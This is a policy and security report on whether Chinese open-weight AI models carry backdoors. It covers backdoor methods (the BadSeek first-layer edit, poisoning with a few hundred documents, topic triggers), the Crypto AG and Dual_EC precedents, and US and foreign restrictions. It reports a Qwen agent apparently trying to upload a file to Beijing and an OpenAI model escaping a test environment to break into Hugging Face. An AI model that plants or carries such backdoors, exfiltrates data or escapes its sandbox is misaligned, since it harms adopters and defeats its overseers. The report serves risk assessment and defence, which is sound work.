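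Cohere, which competes with Alibaba, says it cannot tell whether the behaviour was deliberate. The Ukrainian news report *ШІ модель Qwen від Alibaba намагалася надіслати файл до Пекіна з Канади* (Сизов, 2026) describes a more mundane explanation that researchers soon proposed. Developers train agents in thousands of practice environments and reward them for completing tasks. If those environments routinely saved files to Alibaba's servers, the model could have learned to do the same elsewhere. Cohere co-founder Ivan Zhang said his company's own models had also picked up strange habits in training.

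The details support that explanation. The model tried to send a short test string, not the user's data, and Cohere found no condition that reliably triggered the behaviour. Repeated attempts to send real secrets, especially under one particular condition, would be evidence against it. Alibaba could help clarify the cause by disclosing what its training environments contained, but it had not commented by 27 October (Cornelißen, 2026, *Qwen3.8-Flash-Next*). Cohere's closed environment would have stopped the upload whatever its cause, and an adopter can use the same protection without knowing the developer's intentions.

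### Whether country of origin predicts security

Chinese commentators reject the idea that a developer's location shows whether its models are secure. Global Times' *OpenAI CFO's claim of cybersecurity risks about Chinese AI models* (2026) responds to Sarah Friar, OpenAI's chief financial officer, who had recommended Western models for cybersecurity work. A Chinese expert told the newspaper that deployment, data isolation, access permissions and security management matter more. Xiang Ligang, who heads a technology industry alliance, said Friar's warning served OpenAI's commercial interests. The newspaper also pointed out that OpenAI's own models had escaped from a test environment in July 2026 and broken into Hugging Face's systems.

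The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2026) uses the same incident to argue against a simple ban on Chinese models. Hugging Face used GLM-5.2 to defend itself, so such a ban would have deprived an American company of help against an American one. The Bulletin accepts that Chinese models could contain backdoors.

The test results partly support the Chinese reply. GLM-5.2 resisted hijacking attacks far better than DeepSeek's earlier models, and Kimi K2.5's code was as secure when written for a US agency as for other users, while Qwen3-Coder's was not. Country of origin would not have predicted either difference, though it does predict political censorship fairly well. The expert's precautions are also incomplete, because isolating a model does not address flaws in the code it writes for use elsewhere.

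The studies can't show that American models are free of similar problems. CrowdStrike and Booz Allen chose most of their politically sensitive customers with the Chinese government's concerns in mind, so they were more likely to find weaknesses in Chinese models than in American ones. CrowdStrike acknowledges that other models may have biases triggered by other words. A fairer test would also include customers whom American developers might distrust, and run every model on the full list.

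## How likely a reputable developer is to plant a backdoor

None of the tests of released models could establish intent, so any estimate of how likely deliberate tampering is must be based on means, motives and past cases. A reputable developer here is one with paying customers and a reputation to protect, such as Alibaba or Google. The estimate depends on whether the company's leaders order the backdoor, an employee plants it secretly (perhaps for a government), or an outsider inserts it through the training data.

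### How little a backdoor costs

A hobbyist, sshh12, built a backdoored coding model called BadSeek as a weekend project. sshh12's write-up, *How to Backdoor Large Language Models*, describes training a 7-billion-parameter Qwen coding model for 30 minutes on one graphics card, with fewer than 100 examples. When a user asks for a web page, BadSeek adds a script from sshh12's site. The same method, applied to fraud detection, produces a model that passes any email from that site as safe, however obvious the fraud.

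sshh12 changed only the first of the model's layers, which passes the developer's standing instructions to the later layers in numerical form. The altered layer passes on roughly what it would have produced if those instructions had also contained an order to add the script. The text going in looks innocent, and the later layers are identical to Alibaba's.

sshh12 doubts that the obvious checks would catch a careful attacker. Comparing the weights with the original shows that a layer changed but not what the change does, and a publisher could blame rounding from compression. Code review can miss one wrong letter in the name of a software package. BadSeek does reveal the added order if someone asks for its instructions, but sshh12 thinks an attacker could easily train that out.

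The post reports no test of whether the backdoor survives fine-tuning, and making sure it does would probably take an attacker more work. When Zhan and colleagues planted an agent backdoor in their largest model, they ruined its coding ability. But a company that can pretrain a popular base model has the resources for far more than a weekend's work. It also controls the model's pretraining data, and Hu and colleagues planted a backdoor through pretraining data with almost no loss of general ability. The effort will not stop such a company, but that doesn't show it has a reason to plant a backdoor.

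### What a government can demand

Arguments about Chinese developers usually start with the law. Fedasiuk (2026), in *China's AI Is Spreading Fast. Here's How to Stop the Security Risks*, notes that China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to "support, assist, and cooperate with state intelligence work". A company ordered to alter a model would probably find it hard to refuse.

The state may also become more involved in releases. According to *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open-Weight Models* (Cheung and Wang, 2026), Beijing is moving towards a system in which models with frontier capabilities would face a security review and the most sensitive ones would stay in China. Such a review would bring officials into contact with the developer before each major release, but that would still be very different from ordering the developer to sabotage the model.

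A legal power shows only that tampering is possible. Governments have suspected the Chinese telecoms company Huawei on similar grounds for years, yet Lawfare, an American publication on law and security, notes that nobody has publicly confirmed a case of a Huawei backdoor used for state espionage. The lack of a confirmed case is only moderate evidence of innocence, since successful espionage stays secret. A government also doesn't need a special law to subvert a supplier. It can buy, pay or deceive the company, and American and German agencies have a documented history of doing so.

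### Crypto AG

In 1970 the CIA and West Germany's foreign intelligence service, the BND, secretly agreed to run the Swiss company Crypto AG, a leading maker of encryption machines. DW's *How did US and Germany spy on world leaders?* (2020) recounts how the two agencies rigged the machines to read customers' messages. More than 120 countries bought Crypto AG's equipment. Even the employees didn't know who owned the company. In 1992 Iran arrested a Crypto AG salesman, Hans Bühler, for espionage and held him for almost a year, although he was innocent. The BND sold its half of the company to the CIA in 1993, and the CIA dissolved it in 2018.

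Crypto AG, a respected supplier in a neutral country, worked for foreign spies for decades, and very few people had to know. An AI company could in principle hide a small project in the same way. But Crypto AG knew who its customers were and could supply each of them separately. *NSA Backdoors in Crypto AG Ciphering Machines* (Schneier, 2008) quotes an account in which the US National Security Agency (NSA) rigged the machines differently for different countries. The developer of an open-weight model publishes the same file for everybody, including companies and ministries in its own country, and anyone can keep a copy to study. A model behind a supplier's interface is much more like a Crypto AG machine, because the supplier knows who is using it and can serve different versions to different customers.

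### Dual_EC_DRBG and the Juniper break-in

The random number generator Dual_EC_DRBG is a closer parallel to open weights, because its design was public. Encryption software needs random numbers to make keys, and the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) included this generator in a 2006 standard. It uses two published points, P and Q, on an elliptic curve, a mathematical object whose points can be added together and therefore multiplied by whole numbers. The generator also keeps a secret number s. It computes its output from sQ and its next secret number from sP. Now suppose that whoever chose the points knows a number d for which P = dQ. Then

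d(sQ) = s(dQ) = sP

Anyone who knows d can multiply the point behind one output by d to get the next secret number and predict every later output. The output omits a small part of sQ, but Checkoway, Maskiewicz and colleagues calculate in *Where Did I Leave My Keys?* (2018) that this leaves only 65,536 possibilities to try. As far as published work shows, the generator is secure against an attacker who doesn't know d.

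Two Microsoft researchers pointed out this possibility in 2007, but companies kept using the generator. In September 2013 the New York Times, drawing on documents leaked by Edward Snowden, strongly implied that the NSA had designed the weakness. Menn's *Secret contract tied NSA and security industry pioneer* (2013) then reported that the NSA had arranged a secret $10 million contract with RSA, the security company that became the generator's most important distributor. According to GeekWire, Reuters' sources said the NSA did not tell RSA about the flaw. RSA denied knowingly adopting a flawed generator. In a statement quoted in Schneier's *NSA Spying*, it said it had chosen the generator in 2004, when the NSA had a trusted role in strengthening encryption. NIST (2014) removed the generator from its draft guidance, citing its own evaluation and the lack of public confidence.

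A published Q doesn't show whether anyone knows d, just as published weights don't show whether anyone knows a trigger. Testing the generator's output doesn't help, and testing a model's output rarely does. But the two cases differ in two large ways. Only the holder of d could exploit the generator, while anyone who learns a model's trigger phrase can usually use it and demonstrate it to others. Products also used the generator as supplied, whereas adopters retrain a base model and may damage the backdoor. The generator's history also makes public scrutiny less reassuring. Experts described the possible backdoor about a year after the standard appeared, but the generator was withdrawn only after a leak six years later.

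The case of the American company Juniper Networks is more relevant to infiltration. Juniper used Dual_EC in its network security devices, with its own value of Q. In 2012 someone gained access to its source code and changed that value. Juniper shipped the altered software until December 2015, when it announced that an internal review had found unauthorised code. Checkoway and colleagues concluded that no test of the devices' output could have revealed the change. An accredited laboratory had also certified the software without noticing that a second generator, which should have disguised Dual_EC's output, never ran.

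A reputable company can therefore distribute someone else's backdoor for three years in good faith. An altered line of source code carries over into later versions of a program, but an AI company that trains a new model from scratch produces new weights. To backdoor the new model as well, an intruder would have to act again or corrupt a dataset that the company reuses.

These precedents show that intelligence agencies will subvert a trusted supplier when they stand to gain enough. They can't be used to estimate how often this happens, because nobody knows how many suppliers have never been approached or how many operations are still secret.

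### Whether the risk of discovery deters a developer

A developer can't take back weights it has published, so any evidence of tampering stays on other people's disks. In October 2026, after Cohere reported that a Qwen model had tried to upload a file to Beijing, the security company Check Point was able to replay the moment itself, and did so 64 times (*Backdoor or Confused Agent?*, 2026). A developer that planted a backdoor in such a model would risk being caught by any detection method invented later, as well as by current ones.

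However, current methods for finding an unknown trigger have large gaps. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) argues that open weights don't let anyone conclusively rule out a model adding backdoors to the code it writes. Fedasiuk likewise doubts that any certificate could prove even a moderately sized model free of backdoors. Discovery in ten years would still hurt a company that hopes to be in business then, but it matters much less to a spy who needs one operation to work this year.

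Chinese developers would have a lot to lose if they were caught planting a backdoor. *Two Loops* (2026), by the USCC, a commission that advises the US Congress on China, describes a cycle in which wide adoption leads to improvements, which lead to further adoption. Tech Policy Press says open releases may also bring customers to Chinese cloud services and help start-ups attract investors and staff. Proof of a planted backdoor in one flagship model would put these benefits at risk, probably for other Chinese developers too.

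But malicious intent is hard to prove. *Import AI 408* (Clark, 2025) discusses a backdoor that researchers found in robot dogs from the Chinese company Unitree. Anyone with the right key could control the robots remotely and see through their cameras. It was unclear whether the Chinese state had wanted this access or whether it was something mundane, such as a control system left over from development. A model's slight tendency to write weaker code for certain customers would be even easier to explain away.

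A supplier may survive even well-founded suspicion. Schneier publicly discussed the rigged Crypto AG machines ten years before the company closed, although DW notes that it had long since lost its leading position by then. Chinese AI companies already face suspicion. In Interconnects' *What people get wrong about the leading Chinese open models*, Nathan Lambert, co-author of *The ATOM Report*, wrote in 2025 that many Western companies could not use Qwen or DeepSeek models, even on their own machines, because they came from China. Lambert admitted that this was hearsay. If he is right, these developers would lose fewer customers by tampering than a supplier everyone trusts would, but the tampering would also reach fewer of the organisations a foreign government most wants to target. Crypto AG had the same limitation, since the Soviet Union and China never bought its machines.

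Fear of ruin would also not deter a government that orders the tampering or an employee who does it for money, because the company would bear the loss.

### Whether the backdoor would reach a useful target

The developer of an open-weight model can't choose who adopts it or how they retrain it, so planting a backdoor in a base model is a poor way to attack one particular organisation. It works better for an attacker who needs only a few victims out of many. Suppose 1,000 companies each build a product on the model, the backdoor survives in a fifth of those products, and one company in twenty interests the attacker. About ten products worth attacking would then contain a working backdoor, although the attacker might not know which ones.

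The trigger must also reach the finished product. This is a serious obstacle if the trigger is a nonsense phrase and the product runs inside a company with no outside users, but not if the trigger occurs naturally in the target's work, like the company name in a file path that Hu and colleagues used. Das, Chantasantitam and colleagues (2026), in *Backdooring Bias in Large Language Models*, studied triggers of this kind, assuming that the model's own developer is the attacker. They compared backdoors triggered by particular tokens with backdoors triggered by a topic, such as a politician, as ways to make the model's answers about that topic more favourable or more hostile. Across more than 1,000 evaluations, both kinds worked and largely preserved the model's general ability. Topic triggers were generally better at producing hostile answers, while neither kind was good at producing favourable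 ones.

Innocent people also set off a natural trigger, which makes it riskier for the attacker. If the model produces harmful output whenever anyone mentions a certain politician, thousands of users could notice. The attacker can narrow the trigger, but it will then probably miss the target. They can also weaken the behaviour until it looks accidental, but a weak effect doesn't achieve much. Even if someone had planted the gap that Luria measured in Qwen3-Coder, an attacker who can exploit such flaws would have had a better than even chance of succeeding without it.

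The strongest reason to doubt that a developer would plant a backdoor for ordinary espionage is that easier methods exist, which don't depend on a behaviour surviving someone else's training. A developer that hosts its model already receives its customers' prompts, and Fedasiuk notes that one request to DeepSeek's V3 model can carry up to 100,000 words. An attacker can also distribute malicious files. By April 2025 the security company Protect AI had identified about 352,000 suspicious files across 51,700 models on Hugging Face.

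The exception is a target that is cut off from the internet and brings in very little from outside, because model weights may be among the few things it does bring in. sshh12 imagines such an operation by the United States, in which a backdoored open model ends up inside a foreign military or industrial system and sabotages it. In February 2025 Alex Stamos, chief information security officer at SentinelOne, told Semafor that the risks from weights were more theoretical and would arise if companies gave models more power to control computer systems. Many companies have since done that, so his description of the risks as more theoretical is out of date.

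### Company orders, insiders and poisoned data

The obstacles differ according to who does the planting.

| Obstacle | Leaders order it | Insider acts secretly | Outsider poisons public text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fear of ruining the company | Strong | Weak | None |
| Secrecy | Everyone involved must keep quiet | Must fool colleagues and internal tests | Text must get through data filters |
| Trying out the backdoor before release | Easy | Possible with enough access | Only on a stand-in model |
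| Surviving the developer's own later training | Developer can adjust the training | Depends on the insider's access | Outside the attacker's control |

A state that recruits an insider avoids the risk that executives will refuse or disclose the plan. The Juniper case suggests that a careful change to ordinary software can go undetected for years.

In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) found that an attacker needs about as many poisoned documents to backdoor a large model as a small one. Researchers had previously measured poison as a share of the training data. Larger models train on more text, so attackers seemed to need more poison as models grew, and outsiders seemed to be a shrinking threat. Souly, Rando and colleagues trained 72 models from scratch, with between 600 million and 13 billion parameters, and scattered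 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents through the data. Each contained some ordinary text, then a trigger, then gibberish, so that the model would learn to write normally until it met the trigger and then produce gibberish.

Souly and colleagues counted an attack as successful if the trigger raised perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, by more than 50. The attack failed with 100 poisoned documents, but with 250 it raised perplexity by more than 200 at every model size. The 250 documents came to about 420,000 tokens, or 0.0035% of the standard training data for the smallest model and 0.00016% for the largest. The effect was no weaker in the largest models, although they trained on over 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. Similarly, when they fine-tuned a Llama model to comply with harmful requests after a trigger, success depended mainly on the number of poisoned examples,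 whether there were 1,000 clean examples or 100,000.

Almost anyone could publish 250 documents. But the experiment is a long way from an attack on a real product:

- Gibberish is easy to learn and easy to notice. A hidden flaw in otherwise good code may need many more examples.
- The largest training run used 260 billion tokens, while current base models train on trillions.
- The researchers put the documents straight into the dataset, so they did not test whether a developer's filters would remove them.
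- They did not test whether the backdoor survives the training that turns a raw model into an assistant. In a related test, where the trigger made a model switch from English to German, further training on clean text slowly weakened the effect.

Hu and colleagues' later work fills part of this gap. Their agent backdoor survived realistic later training when poison made up 0.1% of the data, but it worked only occasionally with roughly 500,000 poisoned tokens, about as many as in Souly and colleagues' 250 documents. The two set-ups are too different for an exact comparison, but a backdoor that triggers a useful behaviour probably takes more poison than one that triggers gibberish. Attackers may still be able to plant larger amounts. Souly and colleagues cite an earlier estimate that an attacker could manipulate up to 6.5% of Wikipedia's tokens, which would poison about 0.27% of Dolma, a common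 public training dataset.

### American and European developers

Most of this reasoning applies equally to Western developers. The best-documented precedents are American and German, and Crypto AG's targets included friendly countries such as Italy, Spain and Ireland. An Iranian or Chinese ministry considering an American open-weight model has at least as much historical reason for caution as an American agency considering Qwen. A Chinese expert told Global Times that there is not enough technical basis to assume Western models are inherently safer. The newspaper has an obvious interest in that conclusion, but no published technical evidence on planted backdoors contradicts it.

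Western companies are also targets for infiltration. The Cipher Brief, an American national security publication, warns that China could sabotage US companies' models during training, especially as those companies take on defence work. Poisoned web text can end up in any developer's data, whatever its nationality. Forgepoint Capital, a venture capital firm, suggests that foreign influence could also enter Western models through paid data labelling or through Reddit, which has a history of coordinated influence campaigns, but adds that nobody has shown that this has happened.

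An American or European company can challenge a government demand in court, and its staff can talk to the press at less personal risk than staff at a Chinese company. That should make an ordered backdoor somewhat less likely and its exposure somewhat more likely. It offers little protection if the government deceives the company, as RSA's defenders say happened, or if a lone insider plants the backdoor. Who adopts the model matters as much as where the developer is based, because a government has more reason to tamper with a model to target its rivals than to target a furniture shop in either country.

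### Existing estimates and what should change them

No expert or official body cited here has put a number on the probability. The clearest verbal estimate comes from the AI policy researcher Lennart Heim, who told Fox News it was "pretty implausible" that Chinese developers had deliberately planted the triggers in Booz Allen's study. Heim suspected they were a side effect of training models to follow the Communist Party's line. CrowdStrike suspected something similar in DeepSeek's case. The Foundation for Defense of Democracies, a hawkish American think tank, presented CrowdStrike's results as a sign of growing threats of "adversarial influence and cyber espionage" (FDD, 2025), though such threats could exist even if no one had planted a backdoor.

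Official testing has not produced an accusation either. *Test, Standardize, Restrict* (2026), from CNAS, a Washington think tank that favours tougher action against Chinese AI developers, summarises five CAISI reports on Chinese models as finding serious security vulnerabilities and deep ideological alignment with the Chinese Communist Party. It mentions no planted backdoor, though CNAS would have had good reason to emphasise one. The investment firm Sequoia Capital warns that a model's weights do not reveal rare triggers, but says in *America's Open-Model Paradox* that it is not alleging a backdoor in Qwen, Kimi or any other Chinese model.

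A major developer is unlikely to order a backdoor in a general release, because it would be risking its whole business for an unreliable tool when better ones are available. An insider directed by a state is harder to rule out, because the company's incentives don't restrain that person. Outsiders who could poison the training data are the largest group, but they have the least control over what the finished model does. The estimated likelihood of a backdoor should be higher for an adopter that a capable government would single out, particularly one whose systems are hard to reach by other means.

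Documents or testimony, such as a leaked order or an employee's account, should change the estimate most, and far more than another small gap in code quality. Technical analysis showed in 2007 that Dual_EC could contain a backdoor, but it took leaked files to persuade people that it did, and journalists had to uncover the agreement behind Crypto AG. A developer could lower the estimate considerably by publishing its training data and code and letting an independent team check that they produce a model that behaves the same way.

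The less likely a planted backdoor is to be discovered, the less the absence of any public discovery should lower the estimate. Suppose a reader starts with a 2% estimate that a backdoor was planted and thinks it would have had a 20% chance of being publicly discovered by now. The probability that one exists and has stayed hidden is then 0.02 × 0.8 = 0.016, against 0.98 that none exists, so the estimate falls only to about 1.6%. If the chance of discovery had been 90%, the estimate would fall to about 0.2%.

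## Government restrictions on foreign-developed models

The American restrictions now in force apply mainly to government agencies and their suppliers. They generally do not cover a company that builds on a downloaded Chinese model and sells only to private customers. The most far-reaching federal measure is an order against DeepSeek, published in October 2026. According to The Korea Times' *US orders removal of China's DeepSeek products from federal civilian agencies* (2026), it does not stop private businesses or individuals from using DeepSeek. A company with a government customer faces more risk, because the order may apply to a model fine-tuned from DeepSeek's weights, even one that runs entirely in the United States.

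### How the US government shuts out a supplier

The DeepSeek order rests on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 (FASCSA). The act created an interagency council that assesses whether a supplier's products put government systems at risk and recommends what to do. According to Crowell & Moring's *Off the Supply Chain*, the Director of National Intelligence can turn a recommendation into an order for intelligence agencies, the Department of Homeland Security (DHS) can do so for civilian agencies, and the Department of Defense can do so for defence agencies.

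Inside Government Contracts' *First Order Issued Under the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of order. An exclusion order keeps a supplier out of future purchases and can apply at any level of the supply chain, including to a component inside another company's product. A removal order requires agencies to remove banned products from their existing systems, including those that contractors run for them.

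The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA) covers any risky supplier, foreign or domestic. The first order under the act, described in Morgan Lewis' *FASC Issues First FASCSA Exclusion Order* (2025), was against Acronis AG, a Swiss software company. It barred Acronis from intelligence contracts indefinitely from July 2025, but the government didn't publish it until September. The order gave no reason, according to the National Law Review. A company that depends on a banned supplier may learn of the ban months after it takes effect and may never learn the reason for it.

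### The DeepSeek order

A DHS order dated July 24, 2026, and published on October 20 requires federal civilian agencies to remove DeepSeek AI. It does not cover their national security systems or the systems that hold the most closely guarded intelligence. *DHS Orders Civilian Agencies to Remove DeepSeek AI* (2026), from the small news site Bot Mutiny, describes the order in detail.

Agencies must exclude DeepSeek, its affiliates and their products from all new purchases, including approved product lists and online marketplaces. They must also immediately remove these products and "third-party products and services developed using DeepSeek implementations" from their systems, or request an exception. Bot Mutiny lists third-party products under the removal order but not under the purchasing ban. This gap makes little practical difference, because an agency that bought such a product would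 have to remove it immediately.

An agency that wants an exception must apply in writing within 60 days of the order's issuance. It must give a "compelling justification", such as harm to a critical mission, and describe any other ways of reducing the risk. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), part of DHS, decides whether to grant the exception. The notice is unclear about when the 60 days start. Counting from July 24 puts the deadline at September 22, four weeks before the order was published, while counting from publication puts it at December 19.

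Most of the stated reasons concern data. DHS points out that DeepSeek's servers are in China, that Chinese law gives the state wide access to private companies' infrastructure, and that prompts typed into DeepSeek's applications could reveal useful intelligence. None of this applies to weights running on an American server. The one DHS reason that does apply is that "the models themselves may contain malware or other security vulnerabilities". Bot Mutiny names three of the sources in the order's footnotes: DeepSeek's privacy policy, a security company's analysis of its iPhone app, and a House committee report. The first two are not evidence about the weights.

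### Whether fine-tuned and distilled models count

Many companies have adapted DeepSeek's models or trained other models on their answers, a technique called distillation. Whether the order covers such a product depends on the words "developed using DeepSeek implementations". None of the published accounts quotes a definition of "implementations", which is not a standard term for a model or its descendants. The table gives the most natural reading for several kinds of product an agency might have, but this is an interpretation, not a ruling by DHS.

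| Product on a civilian agency's system | Contains DeepSeek's weights? | Does the order apply? |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek's own app or online service | Runs on DeepSeek's servers | Yes |
| Unmodified DeepSeek model on an American server | Yes | Almost certainly |
| Another company's fine-tune of a DeepSeek model, on an American server | Yes, in altered form | Very probably |
| Llama model that DeepSeek itself trained on its own model's answers | No | Probably, as a DeepSeek product |
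| American model that another company trained on DeepSeek's answers | No | Unclear |
| Ordinary software written with help from a DeepSeek coding model | No | Unclear, but probably not |

An adopter who fine-tunes DeepSeek's weights has plainly used something of DeepSeek's to develop the product. One public example is Deep Cogito's Cogito v2.1, which started from a DeepSeek base model. Hosting such a product in the United States removes the concern about data but not about vulnerabilities in the model, and no published account mentions an exemption for American hosting. To argue that the product is exempt, a vendor would have to show that "implementations" means only copies that DeepSeek runs or supports, which seems a strained reading.

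It is harder to tell whether the order covers distillation by an outside company. Suppose an American company runs a DeepSeek model, collects 100,000 of its answers and trains a Llama model on them. Read broadly, the order applies because the company used DeepSeek's model in development. Read narrowly, it covers only products that still contain DeepSeek's technology. A Reuters report published by KSL as *US banning Chinese AI DeepSeek from government agency IT systems* fits the narrow reading better because it describes the targets as third-party services "using" the Chinese model, though that is a journalist's paraphrase and has no legal weight.

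The order's purpose doesn't settle the question either. A distilled model sends nothing to China and contains none of DeepSeek's weights, so both stated risks look remote. But a model can pick up another model's behaviour by training on its answers, and CrowdStrike found that the Llama model DeepSeek had trained this way wrote less secure code for politically sensitive customers. On the broad reading, where any use during development counts, an agency would have to remove a payroll program because one of its programmers once asked a DeepSeek model to fix a bug. DHS probably did not intend that, and no agency could enforce it.

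A supplier with a distilled model should ask the agency's contracting officer for a written answer before relying on either reading. According to Bot Mutiny, only agencies can request exceptions, so if the answer is unfavourable, the supplier would need the agency to request one.

### What the rules require of contractors

An adopter can break federal purchasing rules without selling a DeepSeek-based product to the government. The Federal Acquisition Regulation's *4.2303 FASCSA orders* (2026) bans agencies from obtaining anything covered by an applicable order, "including contractor use of covered articles or sources". An order covering DeepSeek could therefore prohibit a consultancy from using a DeepSeek-based tool to summarise interviews for a civilian agency's report, even though the agency receives only the report.

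Contracts issued since December 4, 2023 must include three standard clauses on these orders, according to the National Law Review. As first issued, the main clause, FAR 52.204-30, required contractors to check the government's contracting website for new orders at least every three months and to report a violation within three business days. Agencies have since been rewriting their versions of the rules. DHS, for example, has moved the prohibition to section 40.202(e) and simplified the procedure, so a contractor should follow the wording in its own contract.

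Companies that supply the military face separate rules. The Department of Defense can issue its own FASCSA orders and also designates "Chinese military companies". The Federal Register's *Notice of Availability of Designation of Chinese Military Companies* (2026) announced new designations in June. A defence contractor should check the notice for the developer of its base model, even if the model is unrelated to DeepSeek.

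The Commerce Department's Entity List includes Zhipu, the developer of GLM-5.2. The listing restricts what companies may export to Zhipu, but it does not by itself forbid anyone to download Zhipu's models.

### Intelligence agencies, US states and other countries

In December 2025, Congress passed a law against the use of DeepSeek on the intelligence agencies' national security systems, which the later DHS order leaves out. ETO AGORA, a database of AI laws, summarises a provision of this kind. It prohibits "the DeepSeek application, or any successor application or service", requires the Director of National Intelligence to write standards for removing it, including from systems that contractors operate, and allows exceptions for national security and research. This wording fits an app or online service much better than downloaded weights, so the law may not cover a self-hosted model that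 the DHS order would cover on a civilian system.

The state bans are also mainly about apps and data. According to Inside Global Tech's *U.S. Federal and State Governments Moving Quickly to Restrict Use of DeepSeek* (2025), Texas acted first, and its governor, Greg Abbott, spoke of "data-harvesting AI". In February 2025 New York banned DeepSeek's application from state-managed devices and networks. A day later Virginia's governor, Glenn Youngkin, signed an executive order banning DeepSeek on government devices. Governors can change such orders quickly, and Virginia has had a new governor since January 2026, so a supplier should check the current text.

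Local restrictions can be stricter and less clear. George Mason University, a public university in Virginia, forbids students to use its networks to "access or download DeepSeek AI", even on their own laptops. Its removal instructions concern apps, so a doctoral student who wants to download the weights for an experiment on backdoors would need to ask whether the ban applies.

Governments in Asia, Europe and Australia restricted DeepSeek in early 2025, mostly over concerns about data. Italy's data protection authority ordered DeepSeek in January to stop processing Italian users' data. That order doesn't affect a private copy of the weights that sends nothing to DeepSeek. South Korea restricted DeepSeek on government computers in February over data collection and possible leaks, The Korea Times reports. Taiwan barred its government agencies from using DeepSeek. Australia told federal departments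 to remove DeepSeek's products, applications and web services from government systems and devices. "Products" could include downloaded weights, so it is unclear whether Australian departments may use them, as it is for American ones. These terms may have changed since, so anyone supplying one of these governments should confirm them.

### The House investigation

In 2026, two House committees became the first federal bodies to publicly examine private companies' use of Chinese models. The Homeland Security Committee and the Select Committee on China, both under Republican chairmen, wrote in April to Airbnb and to Anysphere, the company behind Cursor. Jones (2026) reports in *House committees probe Cursor parent, Airbnb over Chinese AI* that they asked which Chinese models the companies used, why they had chosen them and what contact they had had with the developers. A letter to DoorDash followed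 in July, and the committees published their joint report on November 20.

The House Homeland Security Committee says the evidence consists of company documents, written answers, internal evaluation records, briefings and closed meetings with experts and federal agencies. Some of it is classified, so outsiders can't assess all of it. The committees call the three companies illustrative. Bot Mutiny's *Airbnb, DoorDash, Cursor Use Chinese AI, House Says* (2026) reviewed portions of the report and found no allegation there that any of the three had broken a law.

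The findings on how companies use these models are the best supported because they come from the companies themselves. DoorDash's engineers had downloaded or evaluated models from at least six Chinese developers. Airbnb and DoorDash had paid those developers nothing, so spending figures are a poor measure of how widely American companies use Chinese models. Prokerala's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026) reports the committees' concession that American hosting makes it much less likely that user data will go straight to China.

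The committees' fifth finding, which concerns the weights, is that Chinese models' behaviour and security "can differ in ways ordinary evaluations may not detect". This is correct as a general statement, but it would be equally true of an American model. The finding is about what tests could miss and is not evidence that someone has hidden anything.

The report ends with twelve recommendations. Smalley (2026), in *US companies’ use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke*, lists several that would affect adopters:

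- a ban on Chinese-developed models in federal contract work and in sensitive functions of critical infrastructure;
- an "AI bill of materials", or list of the models and other components inside a product;
- a standard for recording where a model came from;
- systematic testing of Chinese models;
- a national programme to build American open-weight models.

A committee report has no legal force, but if Congress or the administration adopted the ban, it would affect far more than DeepSeek. Cursor's Composer 2, which is built on Moonshot's Kimi K2.5, might become unusable for federal contract work. The bill of materials would make the ban easier to enforce, since developers don't always disclose which base model they used, as Cursor's case showed.

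None of the three companies immediately responded to a request for comment from The Record, the news site that published Smalley's article. Their side is known only from their answers to the committees, such as Airbnb's about American hosting and DoorDash's about switching models.

Other proposals could tighten the rules. The bill in Congress Docket's *To protect the United States Government from foreign adversary AI* would give each agency 90 days to consider excluding the AI of listed companies in adversary countries. Cooper (2026), in *CNBC*, reported in July that the government wanted to restrict corporate use of Chinese AI. A company choosing a base model for a product it expects to sell for years should treat tighter rules as a real risk, separate from any technical one.

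### Which concern each measure addresses

Officials often use "national security" to refer to four concerns: data sent abroad, tampered weights, commercial dependence and support for a rival's industry. These concerns need different remedies. Self-hosting, for example, avoids sending data abroad but does not protect against tampered weights.

An adopter's existing copy of a model, unlike network equipment, needs no spare parts or updates from its maker to keep working, but the adopter still depends on the maker for new versions. Commercial dependence is therefore less immediate than the committees' preferred comparison suggests. In that comparison, American carriers bought cheap network equipment from the Chinese companies Huawei and ZTE, and Congress later had to fund a $5 billion programme to replace it. The House Homeland Security Committee points out that some new model licences make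 large commercial users negotiate separate agreements, and that Beijing has reportedly considered restricting foreign access to its most advanced models. If new versions came with such limits, a company that had built its staff's skills, software and fine-tuning data around one model family would have to pay, switch or fall behind.

The last concern is about who benefits. On September 8, 2026, the National Security Agency, CISA and the FBI warned in a joint advisory that DeepSeek and five other Chinese companies had extracted billions of tokens from American frontier models since at least late 2024, "likely with Chinese government awareness". The agencies call this copying of American models' abilities malicious distillation. The advisory is not evidence of backdoors in the resulting models, and the DHS order does not cite it.

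| Measure | Does it reach downloaded weights? | Concern it mainly addresses |
|---|---|---|
| DHS order on DeepSeek | Very probably, including fine-tunes | Data sent abroad, and to a lesser extent tampered weights |
| December 2025 law on intelligence systems | Probably not | Data sent abroad |
| New York and Virginia bans | Mainly apps on government devices | Data sent abroad |
| South Korean restriction on government computers | Unclear | Data sent abroad |
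| Proposed ban in federal contract work | Yes | Tampered weights and dependence |
| Proposed American open-weight programme | It bans nothing | Dependence |
| September 2026 advisory | It bans nothing | Support for a rival's industry |

Most current rules therefore address a risk that self-hosting already removes. An adopter can comply with all of them without learning anything about whether the model's weights are sound.

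The committees also worry about misuse, which restrictions on adopters can do little to prevent. Citing public reports, they describe an attacker who broke into South Korean banks in the autumn of 2026 using a Chinese security-testing tool powered by a DeepSeek model. The attacker needed only a copy of the model's weights, so limiting what Airbnb or a federal agency may run would not have prevented the attack.

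### Objections to the restrictions

China's main objection is that the measures are political. After the DeepSeek order, the foreign ministry spokesperson Mao Ning accused Washington of "overstretching the concept of national security". In Global Times' *US lawmakers’ request for information from DoorDash on use of Chinese AI* (2026), Chinese industry experts attributed the House inquiry to fear of losing technological dominance and warned that it would raise costs for American companies and consumers. The warning about costs is hard to dispute. The committee chairmen acknowledge in their letter to DoorDash, quoted in the House Select Committee on China's *House Committees Investigate DoorDash’s Use of Chinese AI* (2026), that companies choose these models for their lower costs, competitive abilities and scope for customisation. The charge of political motives is also partly fair, because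 several of the committees' recommendations are industrial policy. But a government that wants to protect its own industry can still be right that officials shouldn't type confidential material into a service run from China.

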